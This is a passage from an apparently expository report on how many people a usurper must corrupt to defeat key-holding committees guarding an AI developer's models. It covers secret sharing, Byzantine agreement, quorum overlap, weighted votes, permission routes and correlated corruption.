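The change doubled the number of trustees needed to block the count, but it removed the old rule's protection against two trustees colluding, a risk that a reader pointed out in a comment on Schneier's article. Another reader, Clive Robinson, suggested requiring 3 of 5 trustees. This would restore the original protection and tolerate two lost keys, but it would mean finding and training two more trustees.

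Under the old rule, a trustee who disliked the likely result could also have annulled the election by destroying their key, and the other two could not have proved that it was deliberate.

Backups protect against lost keys, but they also give more people access to each key, which can lower the number who must cooperate. An assistant who has a copy of a trustee's key can do whatever the trustee can. Benaloh and colleagues describe three people sitting around a table, each of whom gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Everyone then has two of the three keys, and any two people have all three, so the backups turn a 3-of-3 rule into a 2-of-3 rule without any new cryptography. If the trustees had copied their keys this way without telling anyone, the official threshold would still have been three, even though any two of them could act.

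Shamir suggests balancing the two risks by setting *n* = 2*k* − 1, which gives 2 of 3, 3 of 5 or 4 of 7. Under 3 of 5, the organisation can lose two shares and still recover the key from the remaining three, and an adversary who has seen two of those three still learns nothing about the key.

Shamir's formula is a sensible choice if misuse and loss are about equally likely and equally harmful. Otherwise, rough probabilities can help. Suppose that each of five holders has a 5% chance of being corrupted and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed, and that these events are independent.

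| Rule | Chance that enough holders are corrupted to act | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The percentages for individual holders are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic, because a usurper who can corrupt one holder may well be able to corrupt several. The table still shows how quickly each risk changes. Moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 makes misuse about 40 times less likely and unavailability about ten times more likely.

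Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens after a failure. The IACR lost a month's votes but could hold the vote again. A company that loses a signing key can often replace it, provided the replacement procedure is at least as hard to abuse as the key. If it loses the only key to an encrypted model, it loses the model, and fear of this may lead someone to keep an unencrypted copy. A somewhat lower threshold that people respect is probably safer than a high one that they bypass by keeping such a copy.

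### At the threshold and around it

Shamir's scheme is proven to keep the secret from an adversary who has fewer than *k* shares, but it offers no protection once the adversary has *k*. In the example, three holders who pool their shares learn both the secret and the whole curve, so they can compute the shares of the two holders who refused to join them and even create a valid share for a sixth person. The scheme does not limit what they do with the key or alert the other holders, although some newer schemes make it possible to trace a leaked share to its holder.

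The proof also assumes that an attacker must obtain the key to succeed. A company might divide a signing key among five careful people, but an engineer who can configure a server to load a model without checking its signature does not need any of their shares. Estonia's internet voting system long kept its single decryption key inside a tamper-resistant device. Benaloh and colleagues note that an attacker could threaten the secrecy of the vote without extracting that key, by getting the device to decrypt ballots that still had voters' identities attached.

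They also warn that trustees need a way to check that an election is using the key they created. Otherwise an administrator could replace it with another key and decrypt the votes alone. The trustees would still have their shares, and the theorems about those shares would still be true, but they would apply to a key that nobody was using. An AI developer's servers have the same weakness if one administrator can change which public key they trust.

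## Reaching agreement when some members lie

A server that accepts only changes signed with the committee's key is safe only if everyone agrees which key that is. They must also agree on who sits on the committee, who is chief executive and which version of a model the company has authorised. The keyholders need a single record of these facts, but a corrupt member may try to leave colleagues with conflicting records.

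Requiring a set number of approvals does not guarantee that keyholders will authorise only one version of a model. If any two of five keyholders can authorise a version, two might approve version A while another two approve version B, and both versions would be validly authorised even if everyone was honest. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any two groups of three share at least one member, so honest keyholders who each approve only one version cannot authorise both. But a corrupt member who belongs to both groups can approve both versions, and each group will think its own version is the official one.

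Many safeguards don't need this kind of agreement. If three keyholders must approve every download of a model's weights, approving one download does not contradict approving another, so counting approvals is enough. Agreement matters when two decisions cannot both be valid, as when a board dismisses a chief executive who claims to have dismissed the board. Two conflicting records that both look official would also help Davidson's coup plotter keep the soldiers uncertain.

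### Three members, one liar

Pease and colleagues came to the problem through computers that have to stay in step. Several processors can synchronise their clocks by exchanging times and taking an average, but this fails if a faulty one reports different times to different colleagues. In the version with generals, Lamport and colleagues have a commander send an order to several lieutenants, and they set two requirements:

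1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

Suppose a committee has a chair and two members, Ana and Ben, who all talk by telephone and sign nothing. The chair tells each member whether to run a model or stop it, and Ana and Ben then compare what they heard. One of the three may be a liar.

In one situation, the chair is honest and tells both members to stop, but Ben lies to Ana and says that the chair told him to run the model. In another, the chair lies by telling Ana to stop and Ben to run the model, and Ben truthfully reports his order to Ana. Both times, Ana hears "stop" from the chair and hears from Ben that the chair said "run". When the chair is honest, she must stop to meet the second requirement. Since she cannot tell the two situations apart, she must also stop when the chair is lying. By the same reasoning,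 Ben must run the model when he hears "run" from the chair and hears from Ana that the chair said "stop", so the two honest members do opposite things.

More telephone calls would not help, because the liar can keep the story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that three members cannot tolerate one liar, however many messages they exchange. Lamport and colleagues showed that rough agreement, such as getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another, is also impossible.

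A fourth member, Cal, solves the problem. Ana, Ben and Cal tell one another what the chair said, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If the chair is honest and Cal lies, Ana and Ben each have two true reports and one false one. If the chair is the liar, the other three are honest, so they see the same reports and reach the same conclusion. They need a default, such as stopping the model, in case there is no majority.

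In general, a committee without signatures needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. For example, six members cannot tolerate two liars. If they could, three people could each play two of the six parts. A single liar would control only two parts, so the six-member procedure would bring the other two people to agreement, which is impossible because three people cannot tolerate one liar.

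Seven members can tolerate two liars, but the procedure takes three rounds and up to 120 messages, with members reporting what others told them about what others had told them. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments like these, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. A committee that invents its own procedure should have a specialist check it.

### What signatures and deadlines change

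Ben could mislead Ana because she could not check what the chair had told him. If the chair signs every order, Ben can no longer invent one. If a lying chair sends Ana a signed "stop" and Ben a signed "run", they discover the lie as soon as they exchange the orders, and both can then follow the default. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with signatures nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

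If most members vote as the usurper wishes, the honest ones will still agree, but on a bad result. A committee that decides by majority vote therefore also needs its honest members to outnumber the liars, which takes 2*f* + 1 members. In a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport gives the same figure for systems with signatures.

The procedure with signatures also needs deadlines. Ana must know when she has received every document, because a conflicting order is useless to her if it arrives after she has acted. Deadlines require a known limit on how long a message can take, and clocks that roughly agree. Lamport and colleagues report that without such clocks, or something equivalent, no procedure can guarantee agreement, even if the traitors do nothing worse than fail to send messages.

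A usurper who controls the company's email can make a keyholder miss a deadline without recruiting anyone. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) point out that an attacker could defeat earlier systems by delaying honest machines until the others mistook them for faulty and excluded them. They note that this is generally easier than taking control of a machine. On a committee, someone could lock a keyholder's account over a weekend and then declare that person absent.

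Designers therefore often use a weaker timing assumption, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer introduced in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1984). Messages may take any length of time at first, but after some moment that nobody knows in advance, they arrive within a known limit. A protocol must never produce contradictory decisions, however late the messages are, but it only has to reach decisions once communication has recovered. To tolerate these delays, the committee again needs 3*f* + 1 members, even with signatures.

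### How far two groups overlap

A quorum is a set of members large enough for its agreement to settle a decision. If a committee has *n* members and each quorum has *Q*, any two quorums must share at least 2*Q* − *n* members, because they have 2*Q* places between them and only *n* members to fill them.

If one of those people is honest, the two quorums cannot approve contradictory orders, because an honest member will approve only one. The overlap must therefore be larger than the number of liars:

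2*Q* − *n* > *f*.

The committee must also be able to reach a decision when all the liars stay silent, so a quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members. Putting that largest value of *Q* into the condition gives

2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Castro and Liskov reach the same bound by a slightly different argument. Up to *f* members may never answer, so the committee must be able to act on *n* − *f* answers. But the silent members may be honest and merely slow, in which case *f* of the answers received could be lies. The honest answers outnumber the lies only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

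A committee needs seven members and a quorum of five to tolerate two liars. Any two quorums share at least three members, at least one of whom is honest.

Suppose instead that three members, A, B and C, are liars. They tell D and E that the board has confirmed the chief executive in office, and they tell F and G that the board has dismissed him or her. D and E sign the first order, F and G sign the second, and the liars sign both. Each order now has five valid signatures. The four honest members each signed only once, in good faith, but unknowingly supplied the votes the liars lacked.

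Five members could have authorised either order outright, without deceiving anyone. Three could also have blocked both by refusing to sign, which would suit a chief executive who is already in office and wants to stay there. The same committee therefore has several counts, depending on what the usurper wants, and they change with the size of the quorum:

| Quorum on a committee of seven | Needed to authorise an order outright | Needed to block an order | Needed to get two contradictory orders accepted |
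|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The first row is the most worrying, because many committees decide by simple majority. With a quorum of four, one member can get two conflicting orders accepted by telling three colleagues one thing and the other three something else. Only the quorum of five in the table lets the committee withstand two faulty members whether they lie or stay silent.

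All of these figures count corrupted members, and the usurper may need to recruit fewer. A member who keeps no record of past approvals might sign both orders by mistake, and so help the usurper without joining the plot. But both orders must look plausible to the people asked to sign them, and the liars must prevent the two pairs of honest members from comparing the orders until both have taken effect. The theorem assumes that the adversary can delay messages for that long, which may be the hardest part of the plan when the members share an office.

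Adding members does not always raise the number of liars a usurper needs. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) compares committees of different sizes and criticises the use of a single fixed *f* for machines that fail at different rates and often together. Four members with a quorum of three can produce contradictory orders if two of them lie. Five members with a quorum of four can do so only if three lie, and it still takes two to block a decision. Seven members with a quorum of five can also produce contradictory orders if three lie, and they give a usurper more people to approach. The advantage of seven members over five is that the committee can keep working with two members missing instead of one.

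### A working protocol

Castro and Liskov turned this arithmetic into a system that real computers could run, now usually called PBFT. One member acts as leader. With seven members, it works roughly as follows:

1. The leader gives each request the next number in a sequence and proposes it to the others.
2. Each member checks that it has not already accepted a different request under that number, and then tells everyone that it accepts this one.
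3. A member that has seen five of the seven, counting the leader, support the same request announces that fact.
4. When five members have made this announcement, each member that has seen all five carries out the request, after any with lower numbers.
5. Whoever made the request accepts a result once three members have reported the same one.

The first round of voting prevents two requests from getting the same number under one leader. The second preserves decisions if the members replace a leader who seems to be stalling. Late messages can delay the system but can't make honest members disagree. Castro and Liskov built a file system this way and found it only 3% slower than an ordinary one without copies, which answered the complaint that such protection was too slow to use.

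The last step is safe while at most two members lie, because at least one of three matching answers must then come from an honest member. If three lie, they can convince an outsider of anything. A data centre guard who wants to know which model version the committee has authorised should therefore ask for the order with its five signatures rather than rely on three members' answers.

PBFT lets the group agree on which requests it has accepted and in what order, but it does not check whether those requests are wise. Castro and Liskov note that a user with the right permissions can still write rubbish to a shared file, and that a single corrupt machine can leak whatever it holds. Secret sharing protects against the leak, so a safeguard may need both techniques. Neither prevents an authorised person from making a harmful request that the members have no reason to refuse.

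### Past the bound

The classical guarantee no longer holds at all once more than *f* members lie. In *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, Li and Mazières give the example of a campus where four machines running PBFT decide whose identity cards open doors. One corrupted machine can do no harm, but an attacker who corrupts two can open any door on campus without leaving a record.

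Li and Mazières designed a variant that limits the damage when there are more than *f* liars but no more than 2*f*. The system may stop working, or the liars may split the honest machines into groups with different records, but the liars cannot invent requests. On the campus, an attacker might delay the cancellation of a card and keep using rooms that should now be closed to them, but could not enter new rooms without leaving evidence.

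How much this helps depends on what the record controls. Li and Mazières expect people on the campus to notice within hours or days, when new cards fail to open some of the doors. In a bank, a customer with $1,000 could withdraw it once under each record. On a railway, two groups of signals with records of different trains could cause a collision. An AI developer whose servers hold different records of which model is current can probably repair the damage, but it cannot recall weights that someone has copied in the meantime.

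*Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) describes a way for a group to recover after liars have produced a contradiction. Members who approve two contradictory orders sign both, so with a suitable protocol, every contradiction provides proof against at least a third of the members. The others vote to expel those members, agree on a version of the record to restart from, and continue as a smaller group with a smaller share of liars.

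In a committee of nine with a quorum of six, it takes at least three liars to cause a contradiction. If there are four, the first contradiction exposes at least three, and expelling them leaves at most one liar among six members, too few to cause another. If there are five, two may remain among the six, and they can cause a second contradiction, which exposes them as well. Six liars would leave three honest members and three liars after the first expulsions, so the honest members would no longer have the majority needed to run the recovery.

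| Liars among nine members | Most contradictions they can cause |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 or more | No guarantee |

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that, in a group of any size, liars can cause at most one contradiction if they make up less than five-ninths of the members, and at most two if they make up less than two-thirds. They also prove that no protocol with the same ordinary guarantees can do better. If liars may exceed two-thirds, no protocol can limit both the number of contradictions and how far back the group must go to undo them.

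These results hold only if nobody can forge an honest member's signature, the protocol produces the proofs of guilt, and messages arrive within a known time limit around the attack and throughout the recovery. The limit can be long because the group does not depend on it for ordinary decisions, but it determines how much the group may have to undo. If messages can take up to a day, any decision that has stood for two days is safe. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that without such a limit, there is no fixed age beyond which a decision is safe.

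One earlier approach assumed that an administrator would step in, remove the culprits and restart the system. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that, during an attack, there may be no administrator whose decisions all the participants would accept as legitimate. This objection is especially strong in a struggle over who runs a company or a country. If the usurper is the head of the organisation, the person who would normally step in is the one attacking the record, so a recovery procedure that everyone accepted beforehand would be valuable.

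However, the method works only against liars who contradict themselves. If five recruits on the committee of nine deceive one honest colleague, they have the six approvals they need for a harmful order. Nobody signs a conflicting order, so no proof of guilt appears. Recovery also restores only the record. It can cancel an order to remove a model's guardrails, but it cannot undo what the model did before the cancellation.

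Gong, Franco Camilo and colleagues (2025), in *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR*, offer another recovery method, which does not need the limit on delays around the attack. To guarantee that the group resumes work, they assume that the excess liars want to cause contradictions but not to stop the system. That assumption is reasonable for a cryptocurrency, whose operators earn fees while it runs, but much less so for a usurper, who may want to keep the committee that could dismiss him from deciding anything.

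### What a human committee lacks

Lamport and colleagues assume that loyal generals follow the algorithm exactly. Castro and Liskov require honest machines in the same state to produce the same result when given the same request. Committees rarely have rules this exact. Two honest, conscientious members may disagree about whether a situation counts as an emergency, or whether a deputy may sign for an absent director, and may then act on different records.

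Reading an order aloud to everyone in one room does not guarantee that they will understand it the same way. Lamport and colleagues considered the equivalent for computers, in which every processor reads the same wire, and found that it fails because a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. A vaguely worded order can likewise leave committee members with different understandings, so they have to tell one another what they think they have agreed, preferably in writing, before they leave the room.

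Committees also rely heavily on messages that nobody can verify. A member who reports that "the chair is happy with this" puts colleagues in the same position as Ana on the telephone. Even a signature is of limited use unless it is tied to one decision. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering messages so that nobody can reuse an old signature, and PBFT numbers every request. A usurper could attach an email that says only "approved, go ahead" to any request.

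The overlap argument depends most of all on honest members never approving two conflicting orders under the same number. A well-meaning keyholder may do this because an executive explains that the first order was only a draft, but still counts as a liar under the theorem. On a committee of seven with a quorum of five, a usurper with one such colleague needs only two recruits to get contradictory orders accepted, and a usurper with three needs none. Keyholders should therefore treat a replacement order as a new decision with its own number. It should explicitly cancel the old order and need five new approvals.

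People have one advantage over machines running a protocol because they talk to one another even when no rule requires it. D may mention the chief executive's confirmation to F over lunch, and the plot will begin to fail before either order takes effect. A defender can make this more likely by giving all the keyholders a shared list of numbered orders to read before they sign, and a way to contact one another that the head of the organisation does not control.

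## Listing every group that could act, including those who can change the rules

The numbers 4 and 7 fully describe a 4-of-7 rule only if the seven keyholders have equal power and nobody else can take the action they guard. Real organisations often don't meet these conditions. In Shamir's example, a company president holds three pieces of the key and can sign alone. An administrator with no key may also be able to replace the keyholders. A defender who wants to know how many people a usurper needs therefore has to list the groups that could act and find the smallest.

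### Rules that no threshold can express

Suppose a company's two directors can use an emergency key together, and so can its two security officers, but one director and one officer cannot. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, proved that no threshold scheme can enforce a rule like this, even if some people hold more shares than others. If using the key takes *t* shares, the directors have at least *t* between them, so one of them has at least *t*/2. One of the officers also has at least *t*/2, so that director and that officer could use the key together, which the rule forbids.

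The smallest group able to act has two members, as under a 2-of-4 rule. But only two of the six possible pairs can act here, while any pair could under 2-of-4. A usurper who wins over two of the four people at random therefore has a one in three chance of being able to act, instead of a certainty. The difference matters less if the usurper can choose whom to approach.

An access structure lists every group that can perform the guarded action. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki showed in 1987 how to split a secret for any such list, provided that a group able to act can still act when somebody joins it. Keys meet this condition because a new member doesn't take away the keys the group already has. The access structure covers only what a group is able to do, so it leaves out the possibility that a new member will report a conspiracy.

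The list can be much shorter if it includes only minimal authorised groups, meaning those that could no longer act if any one member left. Under a 4-of-7 rule, 64 groups can act, but the list needs only the 35 with exactly four members, because every larger group contains at least one of them. The smallest number of people who can act is the size of the smallest minimal group. To block the action, the people who refuse must include at least one member of every minimal group. One director and one officer can therefore block the use of the emergency key.

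Benaloh and Leichter split a secret by first writing the rule as a formula, here (director 1 AND director 2) OR (officer 1 AND officer 2). For an OR, the dealer gives the whole secret to each side. For an AND, the dealer splits the secret into random numbers that add up to it. With the secret 13 from the earlier example, and again keeping only remainders after dividing by 17, the directors might receive 5 and 8, and the officers 16 and 14. Either pair can add its numbers to get 13, but a director with 5 and an officer with 16 learn nothing about it. A formula can also include thresholds, such as "any 3 of these 5", for which the dealer uses Shamir's scheme.

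Benaloh and Leichter note that most access structures on a large group would need impractically many shares. A committee whose rule fits in a sentence or two is unlikely to need that many. The formula is useful to a defender even if the organisation never splits a key, because it can describe any combination of people who could act.

### Groups that might be corrupt together

In 1997, Hirt and Maurer approached the problem from the other side, by listing the groups that an adversary might corrupt. An adversary structure is the list of groups whose members can all be corrupt at once without breaking the system's guarantees. Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, summarise when a group can compute any function securely, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power:

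- If corrupted members follow the rules but pool what they see, no two groups on the list may together include everyone.
- If corrupted members may do anything, no three groups on the list may together include everyone.
- If corrupted members may do anything, but everyone can broadcast messages that all the others receive identically, and a tiny chance of error is acceptable, it is again enough that no two groups include everyone.

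The condition about three groups also determines whether members can reach Byzantine agreement without signatures. The chair, Ana and Ben could not agree if one of them might be lying. If three groups on the list together include the whole committee, each group can play one of those three parts, and any one of them might be the liar, so the committee cannot agree either.

A threshold is the special case where the list contains every group of up to *f* members. Three such groups can together include all *n* members unless *n* > 3*f*, the bound from the previous section. For two groups, the condition is *n* > 2*f*.

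An adversary structure can also describe members who are not interchangeable. Suppose that in a committee of seven, A, B and C work in one department, D and E work in another, and F and G are unconnected outsiders. If corruption never spreads between these groups, the list of groups that could be corrupt consists of ABC, DE, F, G and any smaller groups within them. No three of these groups together include all seven people, so the committee can tolerate three liars in A's department, whereas a threshold rule for seven members tolerates only two liars.

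The designer gains this by assuming that no other combination will collude. The guarantee no longer covers a plot between A and F, which the ordinary threshold would have withstood. A usurper has no reason to recruit only within one department, so a designer needs good evidence before relying on such a list.

Members may also differ in how they are likely to fail. Fitzi and colleagues show that three people can compute securely against an adversary who either reads everything the first person knows or takes full control of the second or the third. This could describe a committee whose chair would never lie but has an assistant who might leak. Earlier three-person protocols with the same strength of guarantee tolerated only an adversary who read one person's information.

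This precision requires a longer description. Hirt (2016) notes in *Compact Adversary Structures* that a threshold takes two numbers to state, while a full list of groups, in natural cases, grows exponentially with the number of members. But seven people form only 128 possible groups, counting the empty one, so a computer can easily check them all.

### Votes that carry different weights

Shareholders and members of cryptocurrency projects often have different numbers of votes. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a *k*-of-*n* rule as a special case of a weighted vote, in which everybody has a weight of one and the quota is *k*.

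A person's voting weight can be a poor measure of their power. Suppose three people have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The minimal groups that can make the decision are the first person with the second and the first with the third, so the person with one vote is as useful to a usurper as the person with 49, and probably easier to win over.

Protocol Labs' *Power fault tolerance* (2017) restates Byzantine fault tolerance in terms of the share of power that corrupted participants control, rather than their number. That is the right quantity for the theorems, but a defender also has to work out how many people hold that share. A system that is safe while less than a third of the power is corrupt may fail if one large holder is corrupted.

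Adding up holdings from the largest down gives the fewest people who can reach a quota. In cryptocurrency, this number is called the Nakamoto coefficient, after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Srinivasan and Lee's *Quantifying Decentralization* defines it as the smallest number of entities that together control 51% of a subsystem, such as mining or software development, though it allows other quotas. It then takes the lowest figure across the subsystems it considers essential. In its example, an attacker might have to compromise 57 exchanges but only three miners, so the system's coefficient is at most three.

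Using data from 2017, Srinivasan and Lee gave both Bitcoin and Ethereum a coefficient of one, because most computers in each network ran the same program. They also found that two developers had made 51% of the recorded changes to Ethereum's main program. Neither figure measures how many people a usurper would have to recruit, because corrupting a widely used program may take several people, and someone who has written many changes cannot necessarily release one alone. The method's useful step is taking the minimum over subsystems, since a usurper needs to compromise only one.

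Holders of the UNI token can vote to change the rules of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) reported in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* that two addresses capable of voting together held enough tokens to reach the quorum, which is 4% of the supply. Their first calculation gave one address, but it belonged to the governance system itself, so they excluded it and other addresses that could not vote.

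Two addresses may not be enough to win a vote, because other holders can oppose the proposal. Tokens also count only if their holder has formally delegated the votes. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes real control more concentrated than their figure indicates, because fewer addresses have active votes, but it can also have the opposite effect. The quorum is a fixed number of tokens, so if the largest holders have delegated nothing, it takes more of the remaining voters to reach it. Those holders could still delegate their votes before a proposal, however, and a popular delegate could collect enough votes from many holders to need no partner. One owner may also control several addresses.

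More worryingly, a defender who studied only Uniswap's busiest participants would have missed most of those who could change its rules. Of the 52 addresses able to vote and to open a proposal, 37 neither sent nor received any UNI during the 90 days that Liu and colleagues studied. Token movement looked highly competitive by the standard index of market concentration, yet only five of the 50 addresses that sent the most each week held enough UNI to open a proposal.

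### Acting without a key

A person who cannot perform an action may be able to acquire the right to do so. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out how many people this requires in a simple model of computer permissions. The model represents accounts and files as points on a diagram, with arrows showing who has which rights over what. A "take" right over an account lets a person copy any right the account holds, and a "grant" right lets them give the account any right of their own.

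Suppose only Omar's account can alter a file, and Nadia wants to alter it. Priya, an administrator, can copy rights from Omar's account to Nadia's. Nadia therefore needs only Priya's cooperation to get the right to alter the file, and Omar may never find out.

For larger systems, Snyder first works out how far each user alone can reach along chains of these rights. He then draws a second diagram that links two users if they can pass rights between them. The number of users who must act equals the number on the shortest path between someone who can obtain the right and someone who can deliver it. Bishop's *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1996) gives a similar count for passing on information.

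Snyder calls these people conspirators, but he also observes that an owner could be duped into taking part, so his count is closer to a count of corruptions than of recruits. For example, if Priya believes that Nadia is Omar's holiday replacement, Nadia doesn't need to recruit anyone.

### From routes to a count

The same reasoning applies to permissions outside a computer, such as a board's power to appoint administrators. A defender can carry out the count as follows:

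1. Describe the guarded action by its result, such as "the altered system is running", so that the description includes ways of bypassing the official procedure.
2. List every route to that result, and write down who must act in each one as a combination of AND and OR.
3. Add the routes by which someone can replace keyholders, lower *k*, or change the software that enforces the rule.
4. Replace job titles with names, and count anyone who fills two roles in a route only once.
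5. Find the smallest group in each route, and take the smallest of these.

In a hypothetical system with a 4-of-7 rule, two administrators maintain the list of keyholders' public keys, which the software uses to check approvals. Neither administrator holds a key, but one of the company's five directors does. Members of the software team have no other role.

| Route | Who must act | Smallest group |
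|---|---|---|
| Approve the action | Any 4 of 7 keyholders | 4 |
| Rewrite the list of keyholders | Both administrators | 2 |
| Lower *k* to 1 | Any 3 of 5 directors AND any 1 keyholder | 3, including the director who holds a key |
| Change the software that checks approvals | An engineer AND a reviewer AND a release manager | 3 |

The two administrators can replace four of the listed keys with keys they control and then approve the action four times. The software accepts the approvals because they match the list. Two people can therefore act, although the official rule requires four. Raising the threshold to 7 of 7 would not help, because the administrators could replace all seven keys.

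The other routes also make the action harder to stop. Under the official rule, any four keyholders can block it by refusing. To block all four routes, at least four keyholders, three directors, one administrator and one member of the software team must refuse. That is eight people, because one of the directors can also be one of the four keyholders.

A usurper who is one of the two administrators needs to recruit only the other administrator, or nobody if the other administrator believes the new keys belong to newly appointed keyholders.

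The company could require any four existing keyholders, as well as both administrators, to approve changes to the list. That route would then take six people, and the smallest group overall would have three members. To raise that minimum to four, the company would have to strengthen both the directors' route and the software route, since each takes only three people. Changing a rule should require at least as many people as the action the rule protects, and the software has to enforce this requirement. If the administrators can edit the file that contains the list, a policy against doing so does not remove their route.

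Powers of appointment need the same attention. A chief executive who can make himself an administrator and appoint himself to both required posts can act alone. If the posts must go to two other people, he still needs both to cooperate, but this is much easier to arrange because he can keep replacing them until he finds two who will. He may also make these changes one at a time so that each looks routine.

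### Routes missing from the list

Adding a route to the list can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the procedure gives an upper limit on the number of people who must act. If the defender overlooks a route, the true number may be smaller. In the example, a defender who forgot the administrators would report three, and one who considered only the official rule would report four. Including a route that does not work can make the system look weaker than it is, which is the safer mistake.

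The choice of which subsystems to count can determine the coefficient. Srinivasan and Lee point out that if "founder and spokesman" is counted as an essential subsystem, Ethereum's coefficient is one because of its co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Whether that is reasonable depends on what people would do at the founder's request, which is hard to tell from a diagram of permissions.

Software cannot always complete the list either. Snyder cites a proof by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that, for a very general model of permissions, no algorithm can always decide whether someone could eventually acquire a particular right. Snyder could calculate an exact number of conspirators only because his own model limits changes to a few fixed kinds. A designer can likewise limit the ways anyone can alter permissions, which makes the remaining routes to a right easier to find.

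Some of the most easily overlooked routes lie outside the part of the system that cryptography protects. In its report on blockchains, the security company Trail of Bits describes how participants can gain excessive control through a system's software, network or method of reaching agreement, without breaking any cryptography. A defender can look for similar routes by asking maintenance staff how they would restore service if every keyholder were unreachable, and adding any method they describe to the list.

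Even with a complete list of participants, different methods can give very different results. Liu and colleagues found that an index of how concentrated UNI holdings were ranged from 109 to 2,336, depending on choices such as which holders to include. They recommend publishing a range together with the choices behind it. For a safeguard, "two, if both administrators cooperate" is more useful than "two", because a reviewer can check whether the administrators have that power and look for anyone who could act without them.

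## Testing whether keyholders are independent

A usurper who takes the route through the two administrators needs both of them to cooperate. That would be much easier if they were married, or if the usurper could dismiss either of them, so the number of people who must cooperate does not measure how likely they are to do it together. A threshold may give little protection against a common cause, which is one event or relationship that corrupts several keyholders at once.

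### What the theorems assume

The threshold theorems assume a limit on how many keyholders are corrupted, but they do not assume that keyholders are independent. Under Shamir's 3-of-5 scheme, up to two corrupted holders learn nothing about the key, whether the usurper bribed them separately or they are brothers who joined the plot together.

The designer also has to believe that no more than two keyholders will be corrupt, and no theorem establishes that. The usual argument is that each keyholder is unlikely to be corrupt, so three corrupt keyholders are very unlikely. This argument relies on independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the other, and we can multiply their probabilities only if they are independent. If each of three keyholders has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance that all three are corrupted is 0.05³, or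 one in 8,000, if they are independent, but one in 20 if they are always corrupted together.

### The arithmetic of a common cause

The earlier comparison of misuse and loss gave each of five keyholders an independent 5% chance of being corrupted. There are ten possible groups of three and five possible groups of four, so the chance that at least three are corrupted is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

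Now add a 1% chance of an event that corrupts all five, such as a takeover of the company that employs them. The chance that at least three are corrupted becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

An organisation might respond by appointing more keyholders. If the same event would corrupt the new ones too, this hardly helps:

| Rule | Chance that enough are corrupted to act, if independent | The same, with a 1% common cause |
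|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 7 of 13 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |

Moving from 3 of 5 to 5 of 9 makes the independent risk about 35 times smaller but leaves the total almost unchanged.

Vetting each keyholder separately would not reveal the problem. Each keyholder's chance of being corrupted, including through the common cause, is about 6%. An investigator who estimated that figure correctly for all five but assumed independence would put the chance that three or more are corrupted at 0.19%, about a sixth of the true figure.

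It helps much more to limit how many keyholders one cause can reach. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the results are:

| Keyholders whom the 1% event would corrupt | Chance that at least three are corrupted |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12% |
| Two | 0.26% |
| Three | 1.1% |
| All five | 1.1% |

If the event reaches only two people, the usurper still needs one of the other three, and there is a 14% chance that at least one of them is corrupt. Replacing one of three colleagues with an outsider therefore cuts the risk by about three-quarters, a far larger reduction than the organisation would get from adding four keyholders who share the same weakness.

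Both the 1% and the 5% are invented, and attacks are not random, because a usurper who notices that one threat would work on three keyholders will choose that threat. The arithmetic is still a fair guide to what matters most. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a common cause that can corrupt three keyholders accounts for most of the risk if its probability exceeds about one in 860.

### When a higher fault bound is less safe

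Frank and colleagues, who compared committees of four, five and seven, also object that a fixed fault bound *f* does not account for how a machine's chance of failure changes with age and after software updates. Most failed machines stop, and very few give false answers. Frank and colleagues put ordinary server failures at about 4% a year and one kind of silent miscalculation at about 0.01%.

They suggest that probabilities could also describe trust between people and institutions. A party with a long-standing contract might get a low chance of failure and a member from an enemy state a higher one, and both figures would change with international relations.

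If each machine independently has a 1% chance of lying, their calculations give the following results for PBFT, the agreement protocol by Castro and Liskov:

| Machines | Quorum | Liars needed for contradictory decisions | Possible groups of that size | Chance of being safe from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 99.9990% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 35 | 99.997% |

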